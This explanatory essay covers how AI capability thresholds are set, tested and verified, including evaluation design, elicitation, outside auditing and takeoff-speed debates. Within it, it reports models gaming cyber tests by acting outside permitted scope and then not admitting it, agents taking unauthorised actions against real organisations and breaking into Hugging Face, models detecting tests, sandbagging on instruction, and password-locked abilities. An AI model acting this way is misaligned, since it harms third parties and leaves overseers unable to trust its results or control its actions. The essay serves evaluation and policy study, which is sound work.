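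Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. He offers these figures only as examples and leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

Ideally, testers would recruit people like this, give them all basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, and give half of them the model as well. They would then see whether the group with the model succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the other group. Nobody can run this experiment, because the participants would have to produce and release real weapons.

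Testers can instead set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the job but use a safe substitute. These trials are still slow and expensive. Testers can also put a human expert in the model's place, advising novices by text message. This does not test an AI model, but it shows where novices get stuck and whether remote advice helps them at all, so it also checks the threat model. Testers can later put the novices' questions to a model and compare its answers with the expert's.

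The easiest tests to run are sets of biology and chemistry questions, many of which a computer can mark. They were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote, but they leave out most of what makes the job hard, such as doing careful manual work for weeks and noticing when something has gone wrong.

### Choosing where to put the threshold

Companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In December, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good one:

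- It has a plausible threat model. If developers widely released a model with the capability and no special safeguards, it would add to the risks society already faces.
- Adequate safeguards may be hard to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, developers can simply adopt them as soon as the risk looks plausible.
- The damage without them could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
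- The description is clear enough to guide the design of the hardest useful tests.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

Fraud probably fails the third criterion, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents and limit the losses. Karnofsky kept six capabilities: two involving chemical and biological weapons, two involving cyberattacks, one involving persuasion and one involving the automation of AI research. He and his collaborators had made only rough estimates of the damage, and he thought the case for the cyber thresholds was weaker than for some of the others. A sceptic can therefore reject a threshold before anyone has run a test. The second criterion also selects capabilities that require a burdensome response, and a developer has most to gain from disputing a test result when the response is burdensome.

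The fourth criterion refers to what Karnofsky calls limit evals, the hardest tests that people could in principle run and use within a year or so. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. In another, moderately skilled cyber specialists would use a model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting organisations. He mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information.

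A model that passes a limit eval might still be unable to cause a catastrophe in the real world. But testers would have no harder test that could show this, so Karnofsky thinks developers should act as if the model may well have the capability.

### Why failing an easy test is more informative than passing it

An adviser who can coach a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure can also answer basic questions about it, but many people who can answer the questions could not do the coaching. So a model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the feared capability, while one that passes may or may not have it.

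Some invented numbers show how much a pass and a fail differ in strength as evidence. Suppose testers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has the feared capability, and that a model with the capability would pass an easy question set 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that the new model has the capability, given its result.

| Result | If 10% of models without the capability pass | If 90% of them pass |
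|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| The model passes | 34% | 5.4% |

As long as the test is hard for ordinary models, a failure is very reassuring. A pass is a reason to look further, but the model still probably lacks the capability. Once nearly every model passes, testers learn almost nothing from a pass.

Developers therefore planned to test in stages. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to begin with a simple multiple-choice test and run a more thorough one only if the model did well. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic said it had deliberately set a low bar in its tests for misuse. If a model cleared that bar, Anthropic would consult experts and read the test records closely to find out whether the danger was real or the bar was too low. Anthropic kept the final judgement, as it had under the 2023 policy's provision for false alarms.

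### The autonomy tests of 2023

To test for loss of control, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that were simpler than full autonomous replication but required some of the same skills. One was to set up an imitation of Anthropic's own service and collect customers' access keys. Another was to write a program that would spread to unprotected computers on a test network. The least harmful was to add a feature to some web software. Each task would take a specialist between two and eight hours.

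A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three out of five. Anthropic set the pass mark this low because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If that holds for all five tasks, and the tries are independent, the model sets off the alarm about 77 per cent of the time. A model with a 5 per cent chance on each try would still set it off about 32 per cent of the time. The test was therefore quite sensitive, though it could miss a model that only just met Anthropic's standard.

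Testers could spend roughly $1,000 on computation for each attempt, about what Anthropic thought eight hours of a human expert's work would cost. A full round of 50 attempts could cost up to $50,000. Testers also had to train the model to use computers and not to refuse, and someone had to read the records to see why it had failed. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with improvements costing less than 1 per cent of the cost of its original training, partly because someone who stole the model could make such improvements too.

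The easy tasks and low pass mark were meant to leave a safety buffer between the level of ability that would set off the alarm and the level Anthropic feared. Anthropic planned to test at each fourfold rise in effective compute to protect that buffer, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and later training.

In a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, someone who had helped draft the testing method thought the 10 per cent pass rate and the $1,000 allowance were important, but invited critics to argue that a fourfold interval was too wide. The size of the buffer needed depends on how steadily capability grows.

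*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that it is hard to say what passing half the tasks at a 10 per cent success rate means for society. That is true, and running the tasks more carefully would not fix it. One advantage of the rule was that two testers with the same model, tasks and budget should get much the same answer. But Anthropic had published the sample tasks, so solutions could end up in training data, and it promised to replace any task that a model had memorised. Testers therefore have good reason to keep the questions secret, even though rivals need a test they can all inspect.

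These rules no longer apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around risk reports, and its notes on the safety levels are in an appendix.

### When harmless models set off the alarm

The question sets were the first part of this scheme to lose their usefulness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with doctorates or similar experience scored about 38 per cent on its biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. Models first beat the experts in biology in 2024, and by late 2025 their scores were up to 60 per cent higher than the experts'. AI researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer usefully distinguishes between them. METR (2026) noted that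 many tests based on human abilities stop being useful as models become highly capable.

A developer with a saturated test can keep treating a pass as an alarm and stop for models that may be harmless, or it can discard the test and risk missing a dangerous model until a harder test is ready. Testers have mostly responded by moving back towards the ideal trial, and two studies of models from around mid-2025 show how much the result can change when they do.

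*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people without biology expertise on difficult problems that they could solve at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the novices could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet. AISI ran a test that falls between these two, in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure.

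| What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Models alone answering biology questions (AISI) | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
| Novices solving problems at a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Non-experts writing a workable laboratory plan (AISI) | 4.7 times the odds with AI |
| Novices completing the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

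The laboratory trial found far less danger than the question sets had suggested, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent) and got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their best overall estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out no effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that unpublished AISI studies had found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

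Realistic trials also take a long time. The novices finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. By then, developers had released newer models. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would release models much more slowly than one that used question sets.

The trial may also have tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help given to experts matters more for the worst risks and will come sooner. If so, a test with novices could be accurate and still miss the danger, because it would be based on the wrong threat model.

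Models can also set off false alarms by cheating, because a model may seem to have completed a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for this had tried to cheat on its cyber tests by taking actions outside the permitted scope. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Finding a way round a cyber test may take some skill, but not the skill the testers meant to measure. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so AISI thinks testers will have to monitor them closely.

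### When testers miss what a model can do

Anyone who wants to rule out a capability has to try hard to draw out the model's best performance, a process known as elicitation. In the invented example above, suppose poor elicitation lowers the chance that a model with the feared capability passes the easy test from 98 to 60 per cent. The chance that a model has the capability despite failing the test then rises from 0.1 to about 2.3 per cent.

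Claude 3 Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some biology tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testing might not have brought out everything the new model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

Much of the difference comes from the software around a model, which can let it search the web, run code or break a job into parts. On a standard set of programming problems, AISI found that the best such software raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. The newest models with only basic software did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and software. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI can't tell whether that will last. A developer might therefore test a model properly, find it safe, and be wrong a few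 months later because somebody has written better software for it. Regular retesting helps, provided the developer can still restrict the model.

Testers also limit how much computation a model may use on each task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI raised these limits on seven sets of tests in 2026 and success rates rose by up to 25 per cent. Newer models gained the most. As AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains, the limit therefore affects both how capable AI seems and how fast it seems to be improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind these results, calls them a conservative lower bound, because the researchers used one fairly simple method and other methods might have achieved more.

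This complicates any agreement based on a test score. If two developers adopted the same test and pass mark, the one with the smaller testing budget would identify fewer models as dangerous. METR suggests that a plain score is good enough if spending more hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

People can also be poor at eliciting a model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A trial with novices may therefore understate what a more practised user could do with the same model.

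A model sometimes fails a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse a request that sounds harmful, or a tool may break. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI found both problems when it examined the records of 6,390 test runs. AISI now reads such records more often instead of relying on the pass rate, and it switches off some safety filters to see what the model can do.

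Testing a model at full strength can be dangerous. In July 2026, during a routine cyber test in which AISI's agents had access to the open internet, staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By October AISI had tightened the security of its tests. Stronger containment makes the tests safer, but may also make them less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

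*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can already tell quite often when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a staff member, despite precautions.

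Evidence that this recognition changes what models do is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including control of a simulated robot. Where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-reply tasks and 6 per cent of tasks in which they controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the cases where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since tasks with more obvious hazards may also have been easier to recognise as tests. In one case a model guessed that it was in a simulation and considered refusing, but went ahead with the dangerous action. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which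 kind of awareness the researchers measured.

These findings matter most for tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Capability tests are less vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test and still does its best gives a valid result. The test misses a capability only if the model holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. That December, it also published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging.

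Anthropic had warned in 2023 that a misaligned model two levels above Claude 2 might know enough about its situation to hide its abilities in some tests. If a model can fail on purpose, failing an easy test no longer shows that it would fail a hard one. Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training, which could at least make a suspiciously low score stand out.

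## Who can check the result

Even a developer that tests its model honestly can misjudge what the model can do. Rival companies and foreign governments did not run the test, so they have to rely on the developer's account or on people the developer chose to let in. Shared restraint works best with a signal that every party can see, so it matters how much of a test result outsiders can confirm.

### Four things to verify

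Suppose a company announces that its new model is still below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. An outsider might want to verify that the company tested the same model it is using, tested it well enough to draw out its abilities, reported the results accurately, and then did what its policy promised. A company can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, it might run an excellent test and report the score accurately but not finish the security measures it promised.

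At the end of 2025, outsiders could verify little of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Companies sometimes mentioned evaluators without naming them, and often left out how the tests worked. Each assessment covered a model at a single moment, but companies frequently update their systems afterwards.

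In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but judged the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR criticised the survey for its small sample and coarse questions. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had also seen the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some internal monitoring results, none of which were public.

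A later dispute was over what the evidence showed. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold, measured itself against it and chosen the public wording. METR could challenge the result only because it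 had seen the private figures, and even with them it could conclude only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Outsiders know least about how a company responds when a model crosses a threshold. Anyone can see whether the company has released a model and, if it has, can try to make it answer dangerous questions. But outsiders can't see how well the company protects the model's weights, or whether its staff are using a model whose release it has postponed.

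The table gives a rough picture of who could check what in December 2026.

| Who | Was the test run? | Was it run well? | What did it show? | Did the response follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Partly, as it may miss abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators it lets in | Yes, within the agreed scope | Often, given enough time | Yes, but they can't publish everything | In part |
| Government institutes | For models they test | For their own tests | For their own tests | Rarely |
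| Rival companies | From published reports | Rarely | In summary | Only what the product reveals |
| Other states | From published reports and spying | Rarely | In summary, unless spies learn more | Little beyond what the product reveals |
| The public | From published reports | Rarely | In summary | Only what the product reveals |

British and American government institutes have tested models before release, and in a few cases companies let the institutes see a model's recorded reasoning or internal documents. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or adapt fast enough to do most of the auditing. They want private auditors to do it under public supervision.

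Rivals have examined each other's work directly at least once, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they otherwise learn about one another mainly from public documents. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private.

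### Why so much stays hidden

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may come much earlier. A misaligned model in internal use might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it.

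Some results are also dangerous to publish. A list of the questions on which a model gave real help with a pathogen would show an attacker what to ask. Other details would help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. They are good reasons, but a reader who sees only a gap in a report can't tell whether the missing passage was hazardous, commercially valuable or embarrassing.

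Evaluators who do get inside AI companies have often had little time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

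Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and did so.

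The companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve good relations, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in these terms suggests they are wrong. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and a company deciding whether to hold back would want those comparisons to see whether its rivals are holding back too.

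### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 made some of this voluntary reporting mandatory from January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

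SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its thresholds as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Rivals can therefore see the change but can't block it. The law doesn't require an outsider to repeat the tests. It mainly makes lying riskier, because it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

The European Union's code of practice goes further on the quality of tests. A developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and, as Charnock and colleagues note, must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. There are exceptions, such as when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The public gets a summary at most, so a regulator can check the results more easily than rivals or foreign governments can.

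Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. These audits should help establish whether companies respond as they promised, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't strengthen a weak threshold. Outside these laws, companies have kept a lot of discretion over external testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising it "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it when "available and feasible".

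### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought to address several of these problems by calling on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei considered this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for others.

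By mid-October six METR employees had company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

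Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would also help others use it that way. But many people consider automated AI research one of the most dangerous capabilities, and companies have an unusually strong commercial reason to withhold evidence about it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain even with access to it.

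OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the access OpenAI agreed with four organisations in November was narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains about the narrower access. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run, but this first phase doesn't extend to other runs. Another of the four, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

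Apollo Research has the most clearly stated terms. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

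Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't do the job at all, because it has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Because METR is funded by donations, it is more financially independent than an auditor paid by its clients, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. This independence doesn't answer the point about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have a legal right to examine a bank's affairs, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

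The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and others, asks companies to use several evaluators and give them full editorial control. It asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. On the day the forum published these conditions, Anthropic announced that it would also work with the consulting firm Accenture, and that each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Whether Accenture meets the conditions depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

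Evaluators also disagree about what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute and report on publicly. One such claim at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Cotra thinks most companies' claims are still too vague for this, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can, so that scientists outside the companies can judge it. She seems right about the present, and the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two supports her view. But an agreement to hold back will eventually need something closer to the specific claims Apollo proposes, because the parties have to know whether the agreement's condition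 has been met.

The White House has also backed outside checks, in an accord that six companies signed in September. In early December it published deadlines for carrying out the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

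### Checking between rival states

A company can give METR access partly because both can rely on the same courts to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The United States and China have no comparable way to enforce an agreement between them. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, but considers verification a serious obstacle.

Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a trained model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a matchbox. Counting such files would not show what the models can do. To find that out, inspectors would have to run each model and try hard to bring out its abilities.

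Inspectors would first need to know that they had the right model, since a state could hand over an older one. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would help them confirm that a model at a particular site is the one they tested, but it would provide no information about models elsewhere. The state could also weaken the model before the test. Researchers have trained models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Further training often brings the ability back, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors retrain their most advanced model.

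Testing would reveal secrets to both sides. Inspectors would learn how good the other side's AI is at, for example, breaking into networks, which is information their own military would want. The host would see the test questions and could train later models to fail them.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, but the New START treaty of 2010 allowed American and Russian inspectors to do so on site. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. For AI, the equivalent might be a sealed computer on which both sides run their tests and which reveals only whether the model passed. Such a machine would be hard to build, and getting both sides to trust it would be even harder. Its results would also go out of date as the software around models improved.

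Counting chips could still help. If inspectors know how much computing power a country has and what most of it is used for, they can estimate whether enough is left to train a hidden model. But Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that outsiders can overestimate how much computing power a strong model needs.

Governments could instead share results from their own testing institutes, if they trusted one another's. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American institute, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That raised concerns at home about the institute's independence, and a foreign government has even more reason to be wary. The two countries have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part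 2*. Each government could use a hotline to tell the other about an incident, but not to find one that the other hasn't disclosed.

### How public the signal is

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. Employee-like access has probably brought Anthropic closer to the second level, and OpenAI's narrower arrangements may do the same for the work they cover.

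The thresholds that companies publish are publicly checkable, and so are some tests on released models, which outsiders can repeat. But the results that matter most for restraint concern new models, which only the company and a few invited evaluators can examine. A rival company can now read an outside evaluator's assessment of some of these results, though often without the evidence behind it. A rival state can read the same assessment, but it has little reason to trust an evaluator that works by invitation inside an American company.

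## The assumption that capability grows gradually

Even if every party trusts a test result completely, they need time to act on it. A developer may take a year to protect a model's weights against foreign spies, and governments may take longer to agree on a halt. A capability threshold therefore works only if models pass the trigger long enough before they become dangerous. That depends on how fast capability grows, and on whether it grows smoothly enough for periodic tests to catch a model between those two points.

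### How much warning a buffer gives

Let B be the safety buffer between the trigger and the feared capability. If tests underestimate models by e, a model that has just reached the trigger in testing is already e above it, which leaves a buffer of B − e. If capability grows by g a month, developers reach the feared capability in (B − e)/g months.

The parties may not get all of that time. A model can pass the trigger the day after a test, and if tests are T months apart, nobody finds out until the next one. Building safeguards, or agreeing to stop, then takes another L months. The threshold gives enough warning only if

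(B − e)/g ≥ T + L.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a convenient way to quantify capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Those hours measure the task's difficulty, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than the expert would. Each doubling of the horizon can count as one unit of capability.

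If the horizon doubles every four months, g is 0.25 doublings a month. A buffer of three doublings puts the trigger at one eighth of the feared level. If tests underestimate models by half a doubling, the parties get 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 months of warning. They need 15 months if tests are three months apart and a response takes twelve. To get that much warning, they would have to widen the buffer to 0.25 × 15 + 0.5 = 4.25 doublings, which puts the trigger at about one nineteenth of the feared level.

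The second column below shows the same calculation with growth twice as fast. The last row covers the case in which people fear a model that can do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from a buffer of 3 doublings | 10 months | 5 months |
| Warning needed | 15 months | 15 months |
| Buffer needed | 4.25 doublings | 8 doublings |
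| Trigger as a share of the feared level | 1/19 | 1/256 |
| Trigger if the feared level is 160 hours | 8.4 hours | 38 minutes |

Leading models passed a time horizon of 38 minutes around the start of 2025, when hardly anyone thought they could cause a catastrophe. A sceptical government would have rejected a trigger set at that level as a false alarm.

More frequent testing is of limited help. Even if developers tested continuously (T = 0), the slower case would still need a buffer of 3.5 doublings. The parties could keep the original buffer of three doublings if they cut the response time from twelve months to seven, but in the faster case they would have to cut it to two. Hardly anyone can build strong security or negotiate a halt in two months, so most of the work would have to come before the alarm.

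### The argument over sudden jumps

A large enough jump in capability can cross any buffer between the trigger and the feared level. If one training run produces a model below the trigger and the next produces one above the feared level, testing gives no warning, however often it is done.

Christiano made the best-known case against such jumps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something very valuable, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly less well, because many people are trying and the worse version is worth having too. He expected the world economy to double over four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it ever doubled in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though the world economy has never grown at anywhere near 19 per cent a year.

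Yudkowsky's standard counterexample is human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees have developed almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it had not made even the easy improvements to that ability. AI developers do select for useful abilities, and they make easy improvements as soon as they find them.

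Much of the disagreement is about whether a crowded, well-funded field can leave a very large improvement undiscovered. Christiano thinks this is rare, since competitors will already have found most of the smaller gains around it. Yudkowsky thinks such fields miss important things all the time, and that the history of technology looks smooth mainly to people who fit a trend to it in hindsight.

In 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, described a related break that he called the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI will become good at reasoning in general and then master physics, engineering and psychology without special training in each, much as humans reached the moon without having evolved for rocketry. He expects its abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. This is a problem for the response as much as for the buffer, because developers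 would have built and tested their safeguards on models from before the turn. They might find after a year's work that they had prepared for the wrong kind of system.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events on which their theories differed. One was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it doesn't show that there was a jump, because progress could have been smooth but faster than Christiano expected.

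### Emergent abilities

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, seemed to provide experimental support for the case for sudden gains. It collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger models of the same family did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 with up to several billion parameters could barely add three-digit numbers, while the version with 13 billion was clearly better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

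A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They observed that most of the reported jumps appeared under scoring rules that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they rescored the arithmetic answers by how close they were to the right ones, the models improved smoothly.

The effect is easy to reproduce with a job of ten independent steps, like the earlier example of autonomous replication. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the whole job with probability p^10.

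| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's success rate on each step of a task can rise from 50 to 70 per cent while the model still looks almost useless at the whole task. If the rate on each step then rises to 90 per cent, the model completes the task one time in three.

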